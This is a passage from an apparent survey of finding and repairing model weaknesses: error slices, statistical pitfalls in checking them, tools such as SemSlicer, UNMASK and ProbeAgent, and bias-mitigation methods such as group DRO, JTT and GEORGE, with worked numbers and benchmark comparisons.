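A description can fit every image in a slice without identifying a real weakness in the model. Suppose a model labels 70% of all photographs correctly. The test set includes 200 photographs of snow, and the model labels 140 of them correctly, which is also 70%. A method that looks for errors returns 20 of the snow photographs, 16 of which the model got wrong. Anyone who sees snow in every picture and an accuracy of 20% will probably conclude that the model performs poorly on snow. But on a fresh sample of 100 snow photographs, the model gets about 70 right, which matches its overall accuracy.

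The slice is misleading because the method chose its photographs partly for their errors. An ordinary significance test would not reveal this problem because it assumes the photographs were drawn at random. Under that assumption, the chance of finding 16 or more errors in 20 of the 200 snow photographs would be less than one in 100,000, so the slice would look like overwhelming evidence of a weakness.

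### What people conclude from slices

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people draw correct conclusions from slices. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs, without planting any weaknesses. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino, four from a method called PlaneSpot, and four random samples of photographs in which the network had missed the object, for a total of 60 slices.

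PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, fits a mixture model, as Domino does. It fits the mixture to a compressed version of the network's own last layer, with the network's confidence as an extra coordinate, and ranks slices by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A slice with 20 errors in 40 photographs scores 10, while one with 9 errors in 12 scores 6.75, so PlaneSpot ranks the larger slice first despite its lower error rate.

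Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw the top 20 photographs with the errors marked, described one group on which they thought the network did worse, and selected the photographs that matched their description. Three students described each slice, for a total of 180 hypotheses.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find photographs of the same object that might fit the description, then kept up to 40 that did. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the object. They found enough photographs (at least 15) for 136 of the hypotheses.

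| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Photographs that matched the description, out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

Only Domino's share of correct hypotheses differed significantly from the share for random errors. The students found slices from both Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, but their descriptions of PlaneSpot's slices were not clearly more accurate. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong.

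Earlier evaluations often counted a slice as a success if most of its images matched one description. In this study, the number of matching images had almost no correlation (0.06) with whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses. This comparison included fewer than 90 hypotheses, so a weak relationship is still possible, but checking whether images match a description is clearly no substitute for measuring the error rate.

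The students also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three described the same group for only 25% of the 40 Domino and PlaneSpot slices, including one of broccoli on pizza, and for 30% each described a different group. Some of the differences were small, since the study would treat "children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" as different groups. But a network can do badly on one and well on the other, so a team that disagrees about a slice should test each description separately.

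The study was small, and its participants were students looking at familiar objects. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better or worse. The study also excluded 44 hypotheses for lack of matching photographs, so it provides little evidence about rare groups. The statistical tests treated all hypotheses as independent, although three came from each slice, so the evidence for Domino's advantage is probably somewhat weaker than the reported significance suggests.

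### How a check can mislead

Using CLIP to find matching photographs introduces a selection effect. The network detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to the phrase "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues suspect that CLIP tends to select clear, unobstructed views, so they compared each group with another sample selected by CLIP instead of with every photograph of the object.

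They also tried two other ways of checking the hypotheses:

| Method of checking | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two CLIP samples (main method) | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Compare a CLIP sample with all photographs of the object | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| The same, but select photographs that fit the description better than the object's name | 89% | 67% | 48% |

Domino comes first in every row, which is good evidence for the ranking. But the share of hypotheses that count as correct depends heavily on how they are checked, so 73% is not a general success rate for Domino.

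The searches also seem to have covered the same test photographs that the slices came from, so a sample could include some of the errors that prompted the hypothesis, which would make a wrong hypothesis look better. Small samples add noise too. If a network is 70% accurate both on a group and on everything else, a sample of 15 photographs from the group will still put its accuracy more than 20 points below average about 5% of the time.

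### No complete list of real weaknesses

Checking a method's hypotheses one by one can measure what share of them are correct, but not what share of the model's weaknesses the method found, because nobody has a complete list of those weaknesses. Photographs can be grouped in endless ways, and whether a group counts as weak depends on the threshold. Benchmarks with planted slices provide only a partial list.

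A method can have a high share of correct hypotheses and still miss many of a model's weaknesses. If it returned a single slice and that slice was real, all its findings would be correct, even if the model had fifty other weaknesses.

### Weaknesses that appear by chance

A long search will turn up groups that look weak only by chance. Suppose a model is 70% accurate on every kind of photograph, so no group is a real weakness. It will still get at least half the photographs wrong in about 4.8% of random groups of 20. A search through 1,000 such groups will produce about 48 with an accuracy of 50% or less, and some of them will probably have a plausible description.

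To check a slice, a developer can write down its description, collect new examples that fit it without looking at the model's answers, and measure the accuracy again. If a developer did this with 20 new photographs for each of the 48 groups, about two groups would still look weak. With 100 new photographs each, almost certainly none would. Fresh data also solve the problem in the snow example, because the new photographs were not chosen for the model's errors on them.

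The fresh sample needs to be large enough to keep the margin of error small. At an accuracy of 70%, the margin is about 20 percentage points for 20 photographs and 9 points for 100. For rare groups, even 20 new examples may be hard to find.

A stricter statistical threshold can also reduce chance findings. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* sorts the p-values of $m$ tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

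$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha.$$

It then accepts the first $k$ findings. If the tests are independent, on average at most a share $\alpha$ of the accepted findings will be false. With 100 tests and $\alpha = 0.05$, a single finding needs a p-value of at most 0.0005 to pass, but if ten findings pass, the tenth can have a p-value as high as 0.005. The snow slice would easily pass. The procedure corrects for the number of tests, but not for biased selection within a group.

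### Collecting every example that fits

In the snow example, looking at all 200 snow photographs would have been enough to reject the hypothesis. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a tool called SemSlicer to gather all the examples of a suspected group in text data. A developer who suspects that a toxicity classifier fails on comments about Muslims enters the word "Muslim". SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question, and a language model answers it for every comment, including those the classifier got right. A keyword search would miss comments that refer to Muslims indirectly.

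In the best automatic version of SemSlicer, GPT-4 Turbo first labels eight examples, and a smaller, cheaper model uses them as a guide to label the rest. Yang and colleagues tested this on 26 groups whose members were already known. The average F1 score was 72%, or 76% when a person helped word the question. The automatic version's scores ranged from 97% for book reviews to 30% for comments about men. Some apparent mistakes were probably gaps in the original labels. The team inspected 40 comments that SemSlicer seemed to have included wrongly and judged that 24 belonged.

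The models under test did significantly worse than average on 7 of the 26 groups. SemSlicer's versions of the groups were imperfect, but they revealed all seven and wrongly flagged only one other, a group of test sentences about gay people. Accuracy was 63.8% on SemSlicer's version of that group and 70.6% on the true group, compared with 69.4% for the whole dataset.

Labelling 6,000 comments for one group took about 13.5 minutes and cost $1.70, so a developer can afford to check every hypothesis. The team estimates that crowd workers would have cost $432.

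Seeing the whole group can also reveal that a description is badly worded. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts related to gender and got many that merely contained words like "he" or "she". The researcher wanted texts about imbalances of power, so the team ran the tool again with that description.

A complete slice removes the bias from picking out errors within a group, but not the bias from searching through many groups. If a developer chose the "Muslim" slice because it looked worst among hundreds of topics, its error rate in the same data could still be high by chance. To check this, the developer would need to run SemSlicer on new comments.

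### Changing the suspected cause

A complete slice can show that a model does worse on certain texts, but not what causes the errors. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) look for causes by editing the text. In their main experiment, two classifiers built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictory sentences in the training data often contain words such as "no" and "never". A classifier that relies on these words will tend to fail on sentences that contain them but don't contradict the other sentence.

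UNMASK starts by showing unlabelled examples to GPT-4o, which proposes patterns that might be linked to a label. Each pattern is a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example, so it is clear which examples it covers. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172 patterns. With three possible labels, this meant 516 tests, of which about 26 would pass the usual 0.05 threshold even if no pattern were linked to any label. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure lowered the threshold to about 0.004. Each link also had to hold in a separate 30% of the data, and the researchers kept the ten best patterns.

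So far, the patterns have only been shown to be linked to labels in the data. To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava have GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove it while changing as little else as possible, and use another language model to check that the correct label hasn't changed. They count the pattern as confirmed if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the linked label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant.

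They confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows four of these patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
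| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

The last pattern had the strongest link to a label in the data, but the researchers could not confirm that it affected either classifier's predictions. The test may have missed an effect, because it used only 27 pairs of original and edited examples. The researchers calculated that a test this small had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

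Words such as "stupid" and "superb" were strongly linked to negative or positive film reviews, but removing them changed the classifier's probabilities by less than 1 point on average. The researchers confirmed none of the 13 patterns they could test. The edits preserved each review's opinion, and the classifier could evidently still detect it from the remaining words.

A confirmed pattern is not necessarily a weakness. For a toxic-comment classifier, all ten patterns were confirmed, and the largest fall, 67 points for BERT, came from removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults help make a comment toxic, so a classifier should probably respond to them. The 49-point fall from removing terms for sexual orientation is more worrying. Someone still has to decide whether the model ought to use a cue, and then check whether using it leads to errors.

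The edits often removed several patterns at once, so each drop is an upper limit on the effect of a single pattern. A reviewer who read 100 of the edited examples found that the label was still correct for 94.

### Writing new tests

Existing data may contain too few examples to test an explanation, especially for language models that can do many tasks. A developer can then have another language model write new tests.

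Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, start with questions from existing benchmarks. A language model writes new questions, using web search and Python to work out or verify the answers. Some of these cover new topics, and others are close variants of an earlier question. To choose which question $v$ to build on next, from among those that grew out of a question $u$, ProbeLLM looks for the highest value of

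$$\hat p(v) + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}.$$

Here $\hat p(v)$ is the share of new questions built on $v$ that the model under test got wrong, $N$ is the number of times the search has built on a question, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the search favours questions it has rarely used. Suppose $N(u) = 20$ and $\beta = 0.5$. A question that has led to six failures in ten attempts scores 0.87, and one that has led to one failure in two attempts scores 1.11. ProbeLLM would choose the second because two attempts reveal little about it.

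ProbeLLM then groups similar failures and has a language model describe what they have in common. To keep the description from becoming too broad, the examples it provides include failures from the edge of the group, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, it found 19 groups of failures, compared with 4 among the failures on the original benchmarks.

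Llama-3.1-8B got between 71% and 90% of the new questions wrong, depending on the benchmark. These figures are not its error rates on those subjects, because the search concentrates on questions the model is likely to get wrong, as in the snow example. Repeated failures on close variants suggest that an error is not a one-off. But ProbeLLM writes its description of the weakness at the end and does not test it with new questions.

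*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds such a test for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, such as editing files or querying a database. Suppose an agent calculates a total from a spreadsheet but never saves the report it was supposed to produce. It may tend to stop once it has the result. To check this, ProbeAgent would write new tasks that also require a saved file but differ in other ways, such as a database query with output in another format, and see whether the agent makes the same mistake.

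A failure reveals little about the agent if the task is faulty. ProbeAgent therefore accepts a task only if a reference solution passes, an agent that does nothing fails, and a separate review finds no serious flaws. In 1,451 attempts to build a task, the automatic checks rejected 349 candidates, and the review rejected 638 that had passed those checks. The most common flaw was a shortcut that let an agent earn credit without doing the intended work.

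Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations of agents' failures in this way. They attributed an error to the agent's general behaviour if it recurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks.

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks | 20 |
| Recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| Did not recur | 48 |
| Fewer than three new tasks available | 25 |

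Among the 94 explanations with enough new tasks, about half predicted no repeats of the error. In a separate test, two people judged that ProbeAgent's descriptions fitted 90% of the failures they were shown. That figure measures how well the descriptions fit known errors, not whether they predict new ones, and the same limit applies to the matching photographs in the study of Domino and PlaneSpot.

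An error that did not recur may still be a real weakness. An agent that makes a mistake in 30% of suitable tasks has a 34% chance of avoiding it in all three new tasks. Recurrence also doesn't establish the proposed cause, because every new task contains the suspected trigger. An agent that often forgets to save files might do so whether or not it had to calculate something first. Running it on similar tasks without the calculation would help show whether the calculation matters, much as UNMASK compares each text with an edited version.

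## How does bias mitigation change a model during training?

A confirmed weakness remains until someone changes the data, the training or the model. Most bias mitigation methods change how much weight each training example gets. Some need a group label for every example, while others infer which examples to weight more heavily.

### Training with known groups

Ordinary training (ERM) minimises the average loss, so a small group has little influence. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to large neural networks, minimises the loss of the group that currently has the highest loss:

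$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and $\ell_i$ is the loss of example $i$. *Resampling* still minimises an average, but gives each of the $k$ groups an equal share:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{k} \sum_g \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta).$$

We can compare them by treating the invented table of 1,000 X-rays as training results and using error rates in place of losses. The first row below is the original model, the second is the retrained model from the same example, and the third is a model that does almost equally badly on both groups.

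| Model | Error with a drain | Error without a drain | ERM | Resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 60% | 10.5% | 32.5% | 60% |
| Retrained | 8% | 40% | 11.2% | 24% | 40% |
| Nearly equal | 30% | 35% | 30.5% | 32.5% | 35% |

Each method favours the model with the lowest value in its column, so ERM favours the first, resampling the second and group DRO the third. Compared with the retrained model, the third makes 5 fewer errors on patients without drains and 198 more on patients with drains. The additional errors don't affect the group DRO objective as long as patients without drains remain the worse-off group.

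The table contains only collapsed lungs. Sagawa and colleagues define groups by both label and attribute, so a full training set would have four groups, including uncollapsed lungs with a drain.

Networks train on small batches, and recalculating every group's loss at each step would be slow. Group DRO therefore keeps a weight for each group. After processing an example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size and $\ell$ is the example's loss, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the network in proportion to that group's weight. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.05 and 0.60. With $\eta = 1$, the second group's weight rises to 63% after one update for each group, and above 99% after ten if the losses stay the same. In practice, the losses change as the network improves on the group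 with the larger weight.

This has little effect once a network has memorised its training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. With standard settings, group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. With a weight decay 1,000 times as strong, group DRO reached 86.7%, while ERM fell to 37.8%. Strong weight decay, which FACTS uses to make a network more biased, prevents the network from fitting every training example, and the training objective determines which ones it fails to fit.

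Small groups are also easier to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues compensate for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Resampling is simpler. In the invented example, the model would see each X-ray without a drain nine times as often as each X-ray with one. A developer could instead discard 800 of the 900 X-rays with drains, which is called *subsampling*. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods on two image and two text datasets. Worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% for ERM, 78.4% for resampling, 78.8% for subsampling and 80.5% for group DRO. Group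 DRO's lead came mostly from one text dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each pass through the data took 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 minutes with group DRO.

### Favouring a first model's errors

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by using a first model's errors as a guide. Their method, JTT, trains a model briefly with ERM and collects the set $E$ of training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a second model to minimise

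$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i,$$

where $\lambda$ is the extra weight for errors. The first model must stop early, because a model that memorises its training data leaves no errors to favour. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) identifies this kind of overfitting as a way for JTT to fail.

If JTT gave the 105 errors in the invented table 20 times the usual weight ($\lambda = 20$), X-rays without a drain would account for 41% of the total weight, up from 10%. This improves the balance considerably, but the 40 X-rays without a drain that the first model got right would keep their usual weight. If wrong labels caused some of the 45 errors with drains, JTT would give those labels the extra weight too.

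JTT's error set was mixed in the real experiments too. On Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these were only 19.1% of the set. The published figures imply that just over half of the set was waterbirds on water, which follow the correlation and which an ordinary model usually classifies correctly. Someone looking through these images would have trouble seeing that the model's weakness was birds on the wrong background.

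When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. They suspect these images help because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so giving them more weight makes the classes more balanced. Replacing every image in the error set with another from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only to 86.0%. JTT therefore seems to depend more on the mix of groups in the error set than on the particular images, so a set can be useful for training even if it would make a poor slice.

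Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well errors identify bias-conflicting examples in a task with two classes and two values of the spurious attribute. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples that follow the correlation, and let $\epsilon$ be the rate at which the first model's prediction departs from what the spurious attribute suggests. If this rate is the same in every group, the conflicting share of the errors is

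$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this share is 72%. The share drops to 50% if $\epsilon$ rises to 0.05, because even a low error rate on the large aligned groups produces many errors. In JTT's error set on Waterbirds, the actual share was about 46%.

### Training a biased model on purpose

Other methods try to get a cleaner set of errors by making the first model more biased. *Learning from Failure* (LfF) trains two networks at the same time. If the first network gives the correct label a probability of $p$, its loss is

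$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q},$$

where $q$ controls how strongly the method amplifies the bias. Compared with ordinary training, this multiplies the influence of each example by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, the factor is 0.93 for an example with $p = 0.9$ but only 0.20 for one with $p = 0.1$. The first network therefore concentrates on examples it already finds easy, which mostly follow the spurious correlation.

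The second network gives each example the weight

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ is the biased network's loss and $\ell_D$ is the second network's own loss. Suppose the second network gives "collapsed" a probability of 0.7 for two X-rays of collapsed lungs. If the biased network gives 0.95 for the one with a drain and 0.10 for the one without, their weights are 0.13 and 0.87. A mislabelled X-ray could also get a high weight, since the biased network would probably fail to predict the wrong label.

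Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, amplify the bias differently. Their method, BAM, adds an adjustable term $b_i$ to the network's output $f(x_i)$ for each training example, so the loss becomes

$$\ell(f(x_i) + \lambda b_i,\ y_i).$$

Changing $b_i$ is often the quickest way to reduce the loss on a difficult example, so the network itself learns little from that example. BAM then removes these terms, collects the examples that the network misclassifies without them, and continues training the same network with extra weight on those examples.

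BAM training can also be stopped without using group labels, at the point where the classes have the most similar accuracies. Li and colleagues report that this reduces worst-group accuracy little or not at all on their four datasets. But similar accuracy across classes does not guarantee similar accuracy across groups. If the invented model also classified 89.5% of uncollapsed lungs correctly, the two classes would have equal accuracy, although the model would still miss 60% of the collapsed lungs without a drain.

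### Inferring whole groups

Unlike JTT, LfF and BAM, which produce weights for individual examples, GEORGE produces groups, and d'Eon and colleagues compared these with Spotlight's regions. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. GEORGE first trains an ordinary model, compresses the model's internal representation of each example, and uses the results to cluster the examples within each class. It divides the data more finely than a standard criterion suggests, because small clusters often contain the rare cases on which the model does badly. It then trains a new model using group DRO, with the clusters in place of group labels.

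Better clusters can make mitigation much more effective. On CelebA, one cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but they made up only 14% of it, and GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to 53.7%. With clusters built from the embeddings of BiT, a model trained on a large image collection, blond men made up 93% of the best-matching cluster. Worst-group accuracy then reached 87.3%, close to the 89.3% that group DRO reached with true group labels. On the other datasets, the ordinary model's own representation worked better than BiT's.

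GEORGE falls between mitigation and discovery because a developer can inspect its clusters before the second stage. Sohoni and colleagues inspected its clusters of skin lesion photographs. About half of the benign lesions appeared beside a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of the runs, GEORGE also separated the remaining benign images into distinct clusters. In one of these clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with less than 7% in each of the others.

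An ordinary model had an AUC of 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the benign lesions were limited to those that had needed a biopsy. Discovering this gap was useful because it could help doctors choose a safer threshold for flagging a lesion. The second stage of GEORGE, which trains on the clusters, hardly changed the lower figure, which became 0.876, and reduced the overall AUC to 0.927.

*Environment inference* looks for a split of the data that is useful for *invariant learning*. Invariant learning seeks a representation $\Phi(x)$ whose relationship with the label is the same in different environments, such as different hospitals:

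$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x), e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x), e_2].$$

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start with an ordinary model and search for two environments that violate this condition as much as possible. They then train a new model on those environments with invariant learning or group DRO.

If the first model detects only drains, the most useful split puts collapsed lungs with a drain and uncollapsed lungs without one in the first environment, and the other cases in the second. A drain then always means a collapsed lung in the first environment and never does in the second, so a model that has to work in both cannot rely on drains.

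The second environment contains exactly the bias-conflicting examples, but they don't form a coherent slice because they include both collapsed lungs without drains and uncollapsed lungs with drains. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues found a similar mixture of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. A person might work out the pattern from the mismatch between birds and backgrounds, but training doesn't require anyone to do so. If the first model uses both the bird and the background, the method may find a less useful split.

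An inferred group becomes a discovery only when someone can describe it and check that the model does badly on new examples that fit the description. Garg and colleagues object that, once training is over, earlier mitigation methods don't indicate which hidden group a new example belongs to. Their method builds the groups into the model by repeatedly separating correctly classified training examples from misclassified ones and giving each set its own branch. A new image ends up in an "easy" or "hard" branch, and 73% of images of blond men went to the hard ones. People can inspect these groups, but they still have to work out what the images in a hard branch have in common.

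### Repairs after the main training

A developer can sometimes reduce bias by refitting only the network's final layer, which combines image features from the earlier layers into class scores. The best-known version of this *last-layer retraining*, deep feature reweighting (DFR), uses held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. Last-layer retraining can work if the network already represents both birds and backgrounds but gives backgrounds too much weight, though it can't restore information that the earlier layers have lost.

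*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) splits the training data in two, using one part to learn the features and the other to refit the final layer. This prevents the final layer from relying on features that work only on examples the network has memorised.

Vitry and colleagues extract recurring patterns from a network's activations and suppress the most suspicious ones when the model makes a prediction. This requires no retraining, and it raised accuracy on the worst group by up to 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA.

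Similar repairs now exist for models that answer questions about images. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses models that report an object because they see its usual surroundings. In one version, a language model proposes background cues for an object and a detector finds them in a set of images. Further training then preserves correct answers about images that show the object without these cues, and makes the model less likely to report the object in images that show only the cues. This reduced false reports of objects in several models. The cues have names, so a person could also examine them as possible explanations for the errors.

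### Gains over ordinary training

Many early results compared new methods with a weak version of ERM. The reported worst-group accuracy of ERM rose sharply between 2019 and 2021:

| Source | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Sohoni and colleagues | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 79.7% |

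Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. With equal tuning, JTT scored 85.6% on Waterbirds and 75.6% on CelebA, and most of its earlier advantage over ERM disappeared.

Recent benchmarks also report inconsistent gains. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tuned ERM and various other methods separately on each of seven image datasets. They checked whether each method improved accuracy (or AUC on medical images) for both the better-served and worse-served groups. The table shows how many datasets had each outcome on test data.

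| Method | Both improved | Only the worse-served group improved | Both got worse | Only the better-served group improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

RandAugment randomly alters training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. It needs no group labels, and its designers did not intend it as a mitigation method. Tan and colleagues recommend trying this kind of data augmentation first. In their average results, however, it widened the gap between the groups on five of the seven datasets, because the better-served group gained more accuracy. It therefore suits a developer who wants higher accuracy for everyone, but not necessarily one who wants more equal accuracy.

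Many of the differences from ERM were small. Group DRO changed the worse-served group's score by less than two points on every dataset, so a decline for both groups does not necessarily mean serious harm. Last-layer retraining had larger effects, raising the worse-served group's score from 84.2% to 89.1% on Waterbirds but lowering it from 66.3% to 62.5% on FairFace. In validation, it appeared to help both groups on all seven datasets, possibly because it used the validation data for retraining.

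Tan and colleagues found it easier to get improvements on Waterbirds than on datasets with social groups, and suspect that background correlations are easier to correct. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) likewise found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark could do poorly on another. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that no method succeeds consistently, and attribute this partly to the choice of groups.

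Trade-offs also occur outside image classification. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) tested three mitigation methods on models that predict whether people will stay in treatment for opioid addiction. All three reduced the gaps between groups but often raised the error rate for at least one group.

### The group labels used for tuning

Methods that train without group labels often still need them to choose settings, such as how much extra weight JTT gives to errors or when its first model stops training. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. LfF's fell further, to 44.1% and 24.4%.

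ERM also depends on group labels for tuning. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, tuning without them lowered ERM's average worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points, to 57.9%. JTT's fell by 19.7 points, to 54.4%, below ERM's. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that every method in its comparison, including those designed to work without group information, still relied on it to select the final model.

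A small number of labels can be enough. JTT did as well on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images as with the full validation set of about 1,200. For X-rays, labelling a few hundred images for drains would be manageable, but someone would first have to suspect that drains matter. GEORGE avoids this requirement by selecting the model that does best on its worst cluster, and BAM can use the difference in accuracy between classes. Both methods can miss a group that is spread across several clusters or within a class whose overall accuracy looks normal.

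## Does finding a slice show how to repair the model?

A discovered slice can supply the group labels that many mitigation methods need. But low accuracy on a slice doesn't show what caused it, and the right repair depends on the cause.

### One symptom, several causes

Suppose a model detects only 40% of collapsed lungs without a chest drain. If it misses the rest because such X-rays are rare in the training data, the developer can collect more of them or give them more weight. If the model has learned to treat a drain as a sign of collapse, the developer also needs X-rays of uncollapsed lungs with drains, so that a drain no longer predicts the diagnosis. Those X-rays lie outside the slice, so a developer who looked only at the slice would not think to collect them. And if many of the lungs in the slice were wrongly labeled as collapsed, the labels need correcting and the model is better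 than its score suggests.

Giving extra weight to a model's errors can do harm when some labels are wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training X-rays are mislabeled. A first model classifies those 20 correctly, but they count as errors because its predictions don't match the labels. It also misclassifies 40 other X-rays. If the developer trains the next model with 20 times the usual weight on all 60, the mislabeled X-rays' share of the total weight rises from 2% to 19%.

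Kim and colleagues used the B2T keyword "boar" to find ImageNet photographs of wild boar labelled "pig". Giving these more weight would teach the classifier to call a boar a pig. The keyword "desk" led them to photographs that showed both a computer mouse and a desktop computer, for which the dataset accepts only the mouse. A sensible repair there is to accept either answer.

Some slices are also hard for almost any model. Chen and colleagues distinguish errors caused by the training data, such as those on rare cases, from errors caused by the task itself, such as those on small or hidden objects. They found that the worst 10% of slices overlapped, on average, by 86% among four object detectors and 73% among four pose-estimation models, but by only 31% among three image classifiers. They conclude that the detectors fail mainly because the task is hard, and the classifiers mainly because of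 their data.

This comparison is a useful first check, but shared weaknesses can have other explanations. Three of the detectors learned from the same image collection, and the pose models are four sizes of one design. If the task is the problem, a better camera may help more than a different training set.

### The choice of groups

Even when rebalancing is the right kind of repair, it can fail if the developer balances the wrong groups. Alloula and colleagues tested this on four datasets, each with one attribute that misleadingly predicts the label and another that is unrelated to it.

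| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute | Unrelated attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Tell even digits from odd ones | Background colour | Digit colour |
| CheXpert | Detect fluid around the lung | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Recognise blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling |
| Civil Comments | Detect toxic comments | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

The unrelated attribute divided each training set into two halves. The team selected the data so that the misleading attribute matched the label in 95% of examples in one half and 80% in the other. In the X-ray experiment, a pacemaker was a more reliable sign of fluid in one sex than in the other. Neither attribute predicted the label in the test data.

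A model that relies on pacemakers will therefore seem to treat the sexes differently. The validation X-rays had the same correlations as the training data. With ordinary training, accuracy on them differed by 11.6 percentage points between the sexes and by 5.8 points between patients with and without a pacemaker. A developer who saw these figures would probably try to balance the sexes. But the more serious problem appeared only in the unbiased test data, where overall accuracy fell from 89.8% to 65.9%.

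The team tried four mitigation methods: group DRO, resampling, DomainInd and CFair. DomainInd gives each group its own final layer, and CFair is designed to learn features that don't reveal an example's group. They tested group DRO and resampling with 15 ways of grouping the data and the other two methods with 12, training 306 models in total. Some groupings used one attribute, others combined attributes with the label, and one was random.

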